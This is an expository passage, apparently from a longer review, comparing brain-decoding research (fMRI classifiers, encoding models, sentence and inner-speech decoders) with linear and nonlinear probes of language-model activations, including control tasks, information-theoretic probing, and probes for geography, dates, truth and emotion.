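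The evidence differs even more than the units do. When a human cell responds to one picture out of 100, the number of other things it responds to remains very uncertain. An artificial neuron that fires once in 10 million tokens will fire about 1,000 times in a collection of 10 billion. A half-hour session with a patient would almost certainly miss something like the Colorado neuron's response to tornadoes. Researchers who study artificial networks can also examine every neuron in a layer, including those that respond to nothing obvious, rather than only the cells that happened to lie near a wire. But they still choose the texts, and a large collection of ordinary writing may contain few of the cases they care about.

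Researchers can also give an artificial network exactly the same input twice, without the changes in attention and fatigue that affect a patient. The results can still differ, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many inputs they process together. The *Neuron Persona Library* found that this alone changed about a third of replies when neurons were pushed hard. Of 580 clear cases in which the model took on another identity, 536 reappeared in all three processing arrangements tested. This variation is small compared with a brain's, and researchers can usually remove it by keeping the arrangement fixed.

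Researchers can intervene on single neurons in an artificial network to test whether it relies on weak responses. In recordings from patients, cells with no significant response to any picture still carried information about categories, but the recordings cannot show whether the brain uses that information. Tigges and colleagues set weak activations in a language model to zero and found that very little was lost on average. Whether a brain could also do without its weak responses is unknown, because no existing method can silence thousands of chosen human neurons without affecting their neighbours.

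## Decoding concepts from patterns of brain activity

Recordings of single cells cover only a tiny part of the brain. To study larger areas, researchers record the combined activity of many neurons and check whether the pattern depends on what a person is seeing, hearing or thinking about. Decoding means using the recorded activity to predict what the person is perceiving or thinking about. Decoders can now turn brain scans into sentences that roughly describe a video someone is remembering. But it is often unclear what property of the activity a decoder relies on, and how much of the wording comes from a language model.

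### What the recordings measure

Most studies of this kind use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in the blood rather than spikes. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, extra oxygen-rich blood flows in and slightly changes the magnetic signal. The scanner measures this change in small cubes called voxels, usually 2 to 3 millimetres wide. Each voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity*. The response is slow, peaking about five seconds after the neurons fire and taking at least as long again to fade. A storyteller speaks more than twenty words in that time.

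Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields around the head. Both track changes in brain activity within milliseconds but locate them only roughly. Surgeons can also place electrodes on the surface of the brain or insert a microelectrode array, a chip a few millimetres wide with dozens of fine needles that pick up spikes from individual cells.

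Whether researchers detect anything can depend on the instrument they use. *Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus* reports recordings from three patients who had both arrays and surface electrodes. The arrays picked up information about speech sounds and word meaning, even though the nearest surface electrodes showed no detectable change in signal power.

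### Training and testing a decoder

Suppose researchers want to know whether activity in part of the visual cortex distinguishes faces from houses. They show a person many pictures of each and record the activity of, say, 500 voxels for every picture, so each trial gives a point in 500-dimensional space. They set some trials aside and use the rest to train a classifier to separate faces from houses with a boundary in that space. Then they use the classifier to label the trials they set aside. They usually repeat this until every trial has been tested once, and average the results.

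With 500 voxels and 80 training trials, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing it on held-out trials is therefore the only way to tell whether it has found a pattern that recurs.

A toy example with two voxels shows why patterns can contain information that single voxels don't. Faces produce the activity (5 + n, 4 + n) and houses (4 + n, 5 + n), where n is noise that both voxels share, perhaps because the person's alertness varies:

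| Noise n | Face | House |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | (3, 2) | (2, 3) |
| 0 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) |
| 1 | (6, 5) | (5, 6) |

If the first voxel reads 5, the picture could be a face with no noise or a house with n = 1. The second voxel is just as ambiguous. Averaging the two, as older studies did with whole regions, gives 4.5 + n for both kinds of picture. But the first voxel minus the second is always 1 for faces and −1 for houses, because the subtraction cancels the noise.

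This also makes a classifier's weights easy to misread. Suppose the second voxel recorded only the noise, n. Subtracting it from the first would still leave 5 for faces and 4 for houses, so the classifier would give the second voxel a large weight. A researcher who mapped the weights might conclude that this voxel helps represent faces, although its activity alone is unrelated to faces.

The last step is to compare the accuracy with chance. Someone guessing between two options gets at least 60 of 100 trials right about 3% of the time. Researchers often shuffle the labels, repeat the whole analysis many times, and count how often the accuracy is at least as high as with the real labels. In *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks*, classifiers distinguished two orientations of a striped pattern from fMRI of the primary visual cortex with about 66% accuracy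 in each of two monkeys. This was clearly better than chance, although about a third of the answers were wrong.

### Decoding categories and predicting activity

*Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) was an early demonstration of decoding. Six people looked at faces, cats, five kinds of man-made object and nonsense pictures while a scanner recorded activity in the underside of the temporal lobe. The researchers split each person's data in half and checked whether the pattern for a category in one half correlated better with the pattern for the same category in the other half than with the pattern for a different one. It did in 96% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance.

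Researchers already knew that some regions in this area respond most strongly to faces. Haxby and colleagues could still identify a category after removing the voxels that responded most to it. Voxels that responded most to one category also distinguished among the others. A follow-up, *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition* (Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby, 2004), used a small neural network as the classifier, which generalised with 83% accuracy.

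These results favour a distributed code at the scale of voxels. They don't show that individual neurons respond to several categories, because a voxel that responds strongly to faces and weakly to shoes might contain many neurons that respond only to faces and a few that respond only to shoes.

A classifier trained on faces and houses also can't identify a category it has never seen. Encoding models avoid this limit by working in the opposite direction, predicting activity from a description of the stimulus. Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, scanned nine people as they thought about 60 concrete nouns, each shown with a drawing. The researchers described each noun by how often it occurred near 25 verbs, such as "eat" and "push", in a huge collection of text. They then predicted the activity of each voxel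 v for a noun w as a weighted sum:

activity of v for w = c₁f₁(w) + c₂f₂(w) + … + c₂₅f₂₅(w)

Here f₁(w) is the noun's score for the first verb, and the weight c₁ is how strongly voxel v responds to that feature. If a voxel's weights are 2 for "eat" and −1 for "push", and a noun's scores for those verbs are 0.8 and 0.1, the two verbs together add 1.6 − 0.1 = 1.5 to the prediction.

The team fitted the weights on 58 nouns, predicted the activity for the remaining two, and checked which prediction matched which recording. The match was correct 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This is evidence that the statistics of words capture something about how the brain responds to their meanings, but weaker evidence that the brain uses these 25 features, since edible things also tend to share colours, shapes and sizes.

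In 2016 Alexander Huth and colleagues fitted a similar model to the brain activity of seven people listening to more than two hours of stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. They described each word by how often it occurs near 985 common words. The model predicted activity over large areas of the cortex, and the map of which areas respond to which kinds of meaning was broadly similar from person to person. *Detection of Brain Network Communities During Natural Speech Comprehension* cites this work among the evidence that following everyday speech involves both hemispheres, not mainly the left.

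Vectors from language models have largely replaced these word counts. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* showed that vectors computed from picture captions predicted activity across much of the visual system in people looking at the pictures.

### From scans to sentences

An encoding model can also help decode brain activity. It predicts the activity that each candidate sentence should produce, and the decoder keeps the candidates whose predictions best match the recording. A language model supplies the candidates, since nobody could test every possible string of words. Jerry Tang, Huth and colleagues used this method in 2023 to decode continuous stories from fMRI.

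Researchers scanned three people while each listened to 16 hours of stories, built a decoder for each person, and tested it on new stories. The decoders often captured the gist, though they often got the exact words wrong. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) gives an example in which someone heard "I don't have my driver's license yet" and the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The decoded sentence kept the topic but changed the speaker from "I" to "she" and made a stronger claim.

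The participants also imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify the story from the decoder's output, although choosing among five stories is much easier than transcribing a thought. When the participants watched silent films, the same decoders produced rough descriptions of the events. Both results suggest that the decoders relied on more than the sound of speech.

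The method needed the person's cooperation. A decoder trained on one person failed on another, and participants could defeat their own decoder by naming animals or telling themselves a different story. Tang told Physics World that "this could all change as technology gets better". Part of it had changed by 2025, when Tang and Huth adapted decoders trained on other people to a new person using about an hour of scanning. Silent films worked for this as well as stories. The new person still has to lie in a scanner and pay attention.

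*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) used brain activity to generate descriptions of videos that people saw or remembered. Six people watched short clips, and other people wrote 20 captions for each clip. A language model turned the captions into vectors, and linear models learned to predict those vectors from brain activity. To describe a new clip, the program started with a meaningless placeholder. A second language model suggested words to add or substitute, and the program kept the versions whose vectors were closest to the vector predicted from brain activity. It repeated this 100 times.

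The resulting descriptions picked out the right clip from 100 candidates about half the time, compared with 1% by guessing. When participants recalled a clip instead of watching it, the best of them reached nearly 40%, even though the decoder had trained only on brain activity recorded during viewing. These figures come from activity averaged over five repetitions. They also measure identification, which is easier than accurate description, because "a dog on a beach" may be enough to pick out a clip of a horse on a beach.

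All six participants were native Japanese speakers, but the decoder produced English. Removing the brain's language areas from the analysis made little difference, so the decoder was probably not picking up sentences that participants were silently composing. Horikawa points out that the written cues telling participants which clip to remember could still have affected the recall results, because fMRI is slow and some activity from reading a cue could carry over into the recall period. Descriptions decoded from the cue period were worse, so carryover is unlikely to explain the whole result.

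### Controlling a computer by thought

In 2010 Moran Cerf and colleagues let 12 epilepsy patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe see a decoder's output in real time and try to change it. For each patient, the researchers found four cells that each responded to a different picture, such as one of the actor Josh Brolin and one of Marilyn Monroe. They then overlaid two of the pictures on a screen, each at half strength, and told the patient which one to bring out. Several times a second, a computer counted the cells' spikes and used the counts to make one picture clearer and the other fainter. A trial ended when only one picture was left or ten seconds had passed.

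The patients brought out the right picture in 69% of trials. *Tuning pathological brain oscillations with neurofeedback* cites the experiment as evidence that people can control the firing of single neurons in the temporal lobe. The mixture on the screen at the start of a trial was the same whichever picture was the target, so any difference in firing at that point had to come from the patient. Patients sometimes succeeded even after the wrong picture had begun to dominate. This suggests that concept cells can follow what a person is trying to think about when it conflicts with what they see. But a computer used the spikes to choose a picture, so the experiment cannot show what the rest of the brain does with them.

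Decoding inner speech, the silent voice in which many people think, could let paralysed people communicate. *Decoding Inner Speech Using Electrocorticography* (Martin, Iturrate and colleagues, 2018) reviews attempts to do this with electrodes on the brain's surface. These attempts ranged from decoding simple features of sound to decoding larger units of speech. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from microelectrode arrays in the motor cortex of four people with severe paralysis. Imagined words produced patterns similar to, but weaker than, those for words the participants tried to say aloud. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the researchers' system decoded imagined sentences in real time with up to 74% of words correct.

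It also picked up some uninstructed inner speech, such as numbers when a participant was counting silently. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. They trained a decoder for attempted speech to ignore inner speech, and they kept another decoder off until the user imagined a particular phrase, which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

Decoding inner speech from motor cortex is different from decoding a concept. Inner speech overlaps with ordinary speech in the brain, and Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, found more activity in speech motor areas when people imagined syllables as louder. Motor cortex carries information about how to say a word. "Sun" and "son" require the same movements, but Jamali and colleagues found prefrontal neurons that distinguished them. If a person silently repeated a sentence in a language they didn't understand,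 it might be possible to decode the sentence perfectly from their motor cortex.

### How much comes from the language model?

A decoder that produces fluent sentences may owe much of its success to a language model that knows what people usually say. In systems like Tang's, the two sources combine roughly as follows:

P(word | brain activity, earlier words) ∝ P(brain activity | word) × P(word | earlier words)

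The first factor on the right comes from the encoding model and the second from the language model. Suppose the text so far is "she poured a cup of", and the language model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6, "coffee" 0.39 and "sand" 0.01. If the person heard "coffee" and the brain activity fits that word twice as well as "tea", "coffee" scores 0.78 (2 × 0.39) against 0.6 for "tea" and is chosen. "Sand" would beat "tea" only if the activity fit it more than 60 times as well. Weak brain data can therefore correct a choice between likely words but can rarely recover an unlikely one.

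Without any brain data, the same system would always choose "tea" and would be right 60% of the time. A decoder with 65% accuracy would look impressive even though the brain data added only five percentage points. The right comparison is with the same language model running without the person's brain activity. Tang and colleagues used text generated this way to measure chance performance.

Some studies of EEG have lacked this comparison. In 2024, Hyejeong Jo and colleagues tested several models that supposedly translated EEG into text and found that they could perform about as well on random noise. *Brain-CLIPLM* limits the problem by decoding only keywords from EEG and leaving the sentence to a language model. Its comparisons with control keywords indicate that the EEG contributes information specific to the sentence. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*,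 d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) decoded single words from the EEG or MEG of 723 people, who read or heard five million words in total. Accuracy kept improving with more data, and MEG gave better results than EEG.

Comparing the descriptions with chance doesn't show where their sentence structure comes from, so Horikawa ran several further controls. Shuffling the words of a finished description made it fit the decoded vector less well, so the vector contained some information about word order. When Horikawa trained the decoders on captions with scrambled words, the program produced incoherent strings that still included relevant words. Those outputs should have been coherent if the language model alone had supplied the sentence structure. But the descriptions were much poorer when an untrained model suggested the words, so the search also depends on what the language model has learned.

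These controls cannot rule out a bias towards ordinary scenes. The captions used in training described natural videos, in which dogs bite people far more often than people bite dogs. A decoder could detect only a dog, a person and biting, and still get who bit whom right because the training captions made that arrangement more likely. Horikawa acknowledges this and proposes testing the method on videos made to show unusual events.

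### Does the brain use what a decoder finds?

Even when decoded information certainly comes from the brain, the brain may not use it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that successful decoding is strong evidence of what a pattern of neural activity represents. Its usual defence is that a linear classifier adds up weighted signals, much as a neuron does, so if the classifier can find the information in one step, the next stage of processing in the brain should be able to as well.

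Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier will use any difference that separates the two conditions, including differences that come only from the scanner or the experimental design. A neuron could in principle perform the same calculation, but this doesn't show that any neuron performs it on the same information, since no neuron receives the blood-oxygen levels of a thousand voxels as input.

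Their main example is orientation in the primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns. The columns are less than about a millimetre wide, and an ordinary voxel contains about 25 of them, so their preferences should mostly cancel out. But in 2005, two groups decoded the orientation of gratings (striped patterns) from fMRI of V1. Many researchers assumed that each voxel happened to contain slightly more columns of one orientation than another, and that the classifier combined these small biases.

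Others suspected a coarser pattern, in which the part of V1 that responds to the upper right of the visual field might favour stripes of one tilt and the part for the upper left another (de Lange and Ekman, 2018, *Framing orientation selectivity*). A third possibility was that the signal came from the edge of the picture, where the grating meets its frame. The contrast changes there, and the effect of that change depends on the angle between the stripes and the frame. Neurons with no orientation preference could then respond more to vertical stripes in some places and to horizontal stripes in others.

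In *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018) tested this by showing the same gratings through two masks whose edges ran at right angles to each other. In a computer model whose simulated voxels had no orientation preference, changing the mask shifted each voxel's apparent preference by 90 degrees. The brain scans showed the same shift. A classifier trained with one mask and tested with the other was systematically wrong, scoring below chance, but its accuracy returned almost to normal when the researchers rotated the labels by 90 degrees. The classifier had mostly learned how the gratings interacted with the mask.

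fMRI may still contain a true orientation signal. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, argued that decoding did not need coarse maps, and *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* used spirals that should cancel any preference for stripes pointing towards the centre of view. Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022), in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, analysed scans of eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They fitted one model that could explain effects of edges but not orientation preferences, and another that allowed both. The second model predicted new data better only in voxels with a clear signal. In those voxels, it revealed real orientation preferences that changed smoothly across V1, which is evidence for a coarse map and against a random sampling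 of columns.

V1 does represent orientation, as researchers knew from recordings of individual neurons in animals, but the early decoding results were poor evidence for it. Researchers often have no such check when they study a less familiar area or a more abstract concept.

Higher decoding accuracy in one region doesn't show that the region is more specialised for the decoded information. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study that decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from the human equivalent of area MT, although MT is the area specialised for motion. Failure to decode information from a region doesn't show that the information is absent either. In one part of the monkey brain, researchers could not decode from fMRI which face the animal was seeing, yet recordings of single neurons there clearly carried that information.

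A better test is to compare decoding with behaviour. In one experiment, people judged the shapes of objects while researchers decoded the shapes from activity in two visual regions. Decoding from the early visual areas worked whether or not the person answered correctly, but decoding from the lateral occipital cortex, a later region, worked only on correct trials. This suggests that the judgement depended on activity in the later region. Other studies found that people categorised an object faster when its activity pattern lay further from the classifier's boundary. Ritchie and colleagues find the distance results more convincing because they connect the layout of the patterns to a model of how people decide.

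Their criticism doesn't matter much for a communication device, which is useful if it produces the right words, whatever signal it relies on. The criticism is also weaker when electrodes record spikes, because other neurons receive those spikes. Even then, a classifier may combine the activity of a hundred recorded cells in a way that no neuron in the brain does.

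## Probes: training classifiers on a network's activations

Researchers decode concepts from artificial networks with probes, which they train on activations much as they train decoders on brain scans. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the network's. A probe has an advantage over a decoder of brain scans because it receives the same numbers as the network's next layer. However, determining whether the network uses what the probe finds is as hard as it is for brains. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers built a large catalogue of what activations contain. Many of the arguments about what this catalogue proves date from the same years.

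### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied linear probes to image networks, and two groups that studied language arrived at the same idea independently that year. A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the activation vector of one layer, W has a row of weights for each category, and b has an offset for each. A category's score is the dot product of h and that category's row, plus its offset. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If "noun" and "verb" are the only categories and score 2 and 0, the probability of a noun is e² / (e² + e⁰), or about 0.88.

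The loss is again −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct category. Here the loss is 0.13 if the word is a noun and 2.13 if it is a verb. Training adjusts W and b to lower the average loss. Researchers then measure accuracy on held-out examples. To predict a quantity such as a year, they use linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the activations to the correct number.

Alain and Bengio trained probes at many points of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The probes' error on new images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 77% about halfway through and 31% after the last block. Almost every probe had a lower error than the one before it, although the network had been trained only to get its final answer right.

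This happens because later layers make the information easier for a simple classifier to use, even though a layer can't contain more information about the image than the layer before it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as a table of numbers. Someone facing the lion couldn't read the table fast enough to escape, even though it contains everything in the picture.

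They also found that a probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, a few layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe's accuracy therefore means little without a comparison to the accuracy on an untrained network.

### Why researchers prefer linear probes

Linear probes are usually justified by the argument that a later neuron could read whatever a linear classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues rejected this argument for brain scans, but it is stronger for artificial networks, because their later neurons do receive the activations that the probe reads. A linear probe is also too simple to compute much by itself. By contrast, a large image-recognition network used as a probe on raw pixels would find the dogs in them, but we would learn nothing interesting about the pixels.

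A linear probe can miss properties that depend on combinations of activations. Suppose one neuron is active (1) when a sentence's subject is plural and silent (0) otherwise, and another does the same for the verb. Subject and verb agree if both neurons are active or both are silent. To detect agreement, a linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and offset b must give a positive score in those two cases, so b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0. It must give a negative score when only one neuron is active, so w₁ + b < 0 and w₂ + b < 0. Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no such probe exists. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of neurons between the activations and the answer can easily detect agreement.

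### Control tasks

A more powerful probe can also succeed by memorising. English words mostly keep the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word from the activations can label "the" and "dog" correctly by using labels memorised in training, even if the network does not represent parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they built a control task that randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags and keeps it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

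They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes predict the real tags equally well. But the large nonlinear probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it mostly didn't help.

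Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this. An untrained version of the model reached 96.3% accuracy, almost matching the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

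Control tasks have drawn two objections. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels drops substantially when the probe reads a randomly initialised model, so this accuracy does not measure the probe's power alone. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, see no reason to penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. The first objection limits what selectivity can measure, but if a probe can learn arbitrary labels about as well as real ones, its success on the real ones still needs other support.

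### Information and ease of access

At a more basic level, Pimentel and colleagues object that if a probe is meant to measure information in Shannon's sense, as in Harding's account, researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train, because a weak one underestimates the information in the activations.

But the best possible probe would reveal nothing about the network. A network computes its activations from the input, so they cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues add the mild assumption that BERT never produces exactly the same vector for two different contexts. Someone could then, in principle, recover the sentence from BERT's vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does.

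Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. For English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 given BERT's, so context added only 0.16 bits of information. In six of the eleven languages tested, the estimate for BERT was no better than for fastText. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot contain less information about part of speech than fastText's, since they also reveal which word is present. With limited training data, the probes did not extract all the information in BERT's vectors, so Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract.

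Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure this. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first small block at full price. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total cost is

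L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next. A label that the probe already predicts with 99% confidence costs about 0.01 bits, and one it gives even odds costs 1 bit. If the activations make a property easy to read, the probe learns it from few examples and the message is short.

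Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison with a nonlinear probe on ELMo's first layer. The probe was only somewhat more accurate on real tags (97.5%) than on random ones (91.9%). But sending the real tags took about 96,000 bits, or roughly a tenth of a bit per word, while sending the random ones took about 515,000, or more than half a bit per word. A second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave a similar ratio. The results also changed little across ten versions of the probe, whereas accuracy on random labels depends heavily on the probe's size.

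### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained the best-known probes of what language models have learned about the world. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama-2 models, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and trained linear regressions to predict latitude and longitude from it. They also trained probes to predict the coordinates of places in the United States and New York City, and the dates of historical figures' deaths, works of art and news headlines.

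They measured fit with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average gives 0. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the linear probes reached 0.91 for places worldwide and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for New York, where most of the places are obscure. Fit improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better, reaching 0.93 for places worldwide, so a weighted sum of the activations could recover most of the information that either kind of probe could find.

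A probe can predict locations well even if the model contains no map. Suppose the model has one direction for "in France", another for "in Japan", and so on. A probe could give the first a weight of 46 and the second a weight of 36 to predict roughly the right latitude for every French and Japanese town. The geography would then come from the labels used to train the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility and tested it by leaving out one country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would give 0.5. The error was 0.07 when the probe's training data included other places in the country and 0.16 when it didn't. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance, which they consider weak evidence for a real spatial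 code.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) added a comparison that the original study lacked, replacing Llama-2's activations with static word vectors averaged over each name. These vectors record only which words tend to occur near each other. Probes trained on them reached an R² of about 0.5 for both coordinates and year of death, compared with 0.88 and 0.78 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Some of the associations are easy to recognise. Names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and names of places further west were closer to American universities.

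Part of Llama-2's advantage comes from identifying which place a name refers to. When Barenholtz used vectors trained on links between Wikipedia articles, with one vector for each place or person, the fit rose to 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. Llama-2 reached about 0.9 and 0.82 on the same items. Its typical error for a place was still 758 kilometres, against 2,448 for the Wikipedia vectors. The comparison unfairly favoured the Wikipedia vectors, because someone had already matched each one to the right article.

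Most of the probes' accuracy comes from identifying the country. Guessing the average position of places in each place's country would score 0.96 for latitude, well above Llama-2. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35. But the activations do contain some finer geography. When Barenholtz removed everything that identified the country and trained new probes on what was left, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55. When he left out whole continents, every set of vectors, including Llama-2's, did worse than guessing the average.

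This is strong evidence that probe accuracy alone can't distinguish a map from a large set of word associations, but weaker evidence that Llama-2 has no map. The model learned from text, so any map it has must have come from word associations. Finding the same information in simpler vectors doesn't show whether the model has built a map from it, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that it does.

*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) uses projection to find chronological and spatial order in the output vectors of embedding models, without training a probe. This avoids the worry that a probe learned its geography from the labels, but word associations could still explain the result.

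Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, returned to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and let the data determine what to predict. An ordinary probe looks for weights w that make w · h + b match the year z. Modell's method chooses a function f(z) at the same time, to minimise

Σ (f(z) − w · h − b)²

with limits that keep f from being constant or too wiggly. Some of the resulting functions were easier to read from the activations than the year itself. After rotation into a simpler form, they roughly picked out individual decades, and the same method applied to American places picked out many of the states. That fits Barenholtz's finding that much of the readable information concerns which group something belongs to.

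### True and false statements

A probe for truth would be more useful than one for latitude, but it is easier to get wrong. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that these probes failed on statements containing the word "not".

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest how this can happen. In a set of statements like "The city of Paris is in France", the true ones also pair a city with a country that often appears near it in text. Suppose the activations contain both truth and close association, each +1 or −1, and the probe's score is truth plus twice association:

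| Statement | Truth | Association | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +3 | true |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −3 | false |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | +1 | true |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 | false |

This probe gets every plain statement right and every negated one wrong. Testing it on held-out plain statements would not expose the problem, but training on both kinds would, because association then predicts truth only half the time, which is no better than chance.

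Marks and Tegmark found that probes generalised better when the training data included such opposites, and when the model was larger. In the Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters, the directions representing truth for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were opposite, while in the 70-billion model the two shared a direction. In both models, probes trained only on these number comparisons classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. The two topics have so little in common that it is hard to think of a cue they share other than truth.

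The truth probes must have been detecting something besides how probable a sentence is. To test whether probability could explain their results, the researchers trained other probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of text that made no factual claims. These probes did worse than chance on some of the true-or-false statements, especially where the false version was more probable, as with "The city of Paris is not in France".

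The probes may still not have been detecting truth. All the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the true ones were also the ones commonly believed. The researchers also chose facts that the models were very likely to have learned. A probe trained on such facts could be tracking what is true or what the model represents as true, and only statements that the model gets wrong would separate the two.

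### Pain and emotion in newer models

Some researchers have recently probed models for properties that sound more like inner states. In 2026 Tagliabue and colleagues reported that a direction in each of 25 open models separated descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and other experiences. Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories whose writer was told never to name the emotion.

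Barenholtz tested static word vectors on both designs. For pain, he used the original sentences. The static vectors scored a painful sentence higher than a control 85–88% of the time, compared with 91–100% for the language models. For emotion, the original stories were not public, so he used stories from an independent replication with 12 emotions. The static vectors identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Stories that avoid the word "desperate" evidently still contain other words associated with desperation.

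The language models did clearly better on a harder comparison. Their pain directions also separated pain from intense positive experiences, which static vectors did only weakly. This is probably the better test, because the two sets of sentences are similar in intensity but differ in what is happening to the person.

### When and where a concept becomes readable

Most probing studies examine a finished model. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes at 19 points during the training of two small Pythia models. The probes covered 12 properties, such as part of speech and word frequency. A language model is trained only to predict the next token, and the researchers wanted to know when this objective affects a particular concept.

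At each point they calculated the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would affect the prediction most. They then measured what share of the squared gradient lay along the directions the probe used, and compared it with the share for a control probe trained on random labels. If the two probes use equally many directions, the measure, Concept Energy, comes to

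log₂(share for the concept / share for the control)

If 6% of the squared gradient lies along the part-of-speech directions and 3% lies along the control directions, the result is 1.

Concept Energy reached its first clear peak before the probe's selectivity rose fastest for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. But this result depends on how the timing of Concept Energy is defined. The counts fall to 8 and 7 with the highest peak instead of the first, and to 4 and 4 with the point at which half the total Concept Energy has accumulated. Wang and colleagues also warn that the measure does not show that a model relies on a concept.

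Their comparison with behaviour is more informative about probes. In the smaller model, the probe for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around training step 300, while the model's own preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest around step 1,400. So for over a thousand steps, a probe could find information about agreement that had not yet had its main effect on the model's preferences.

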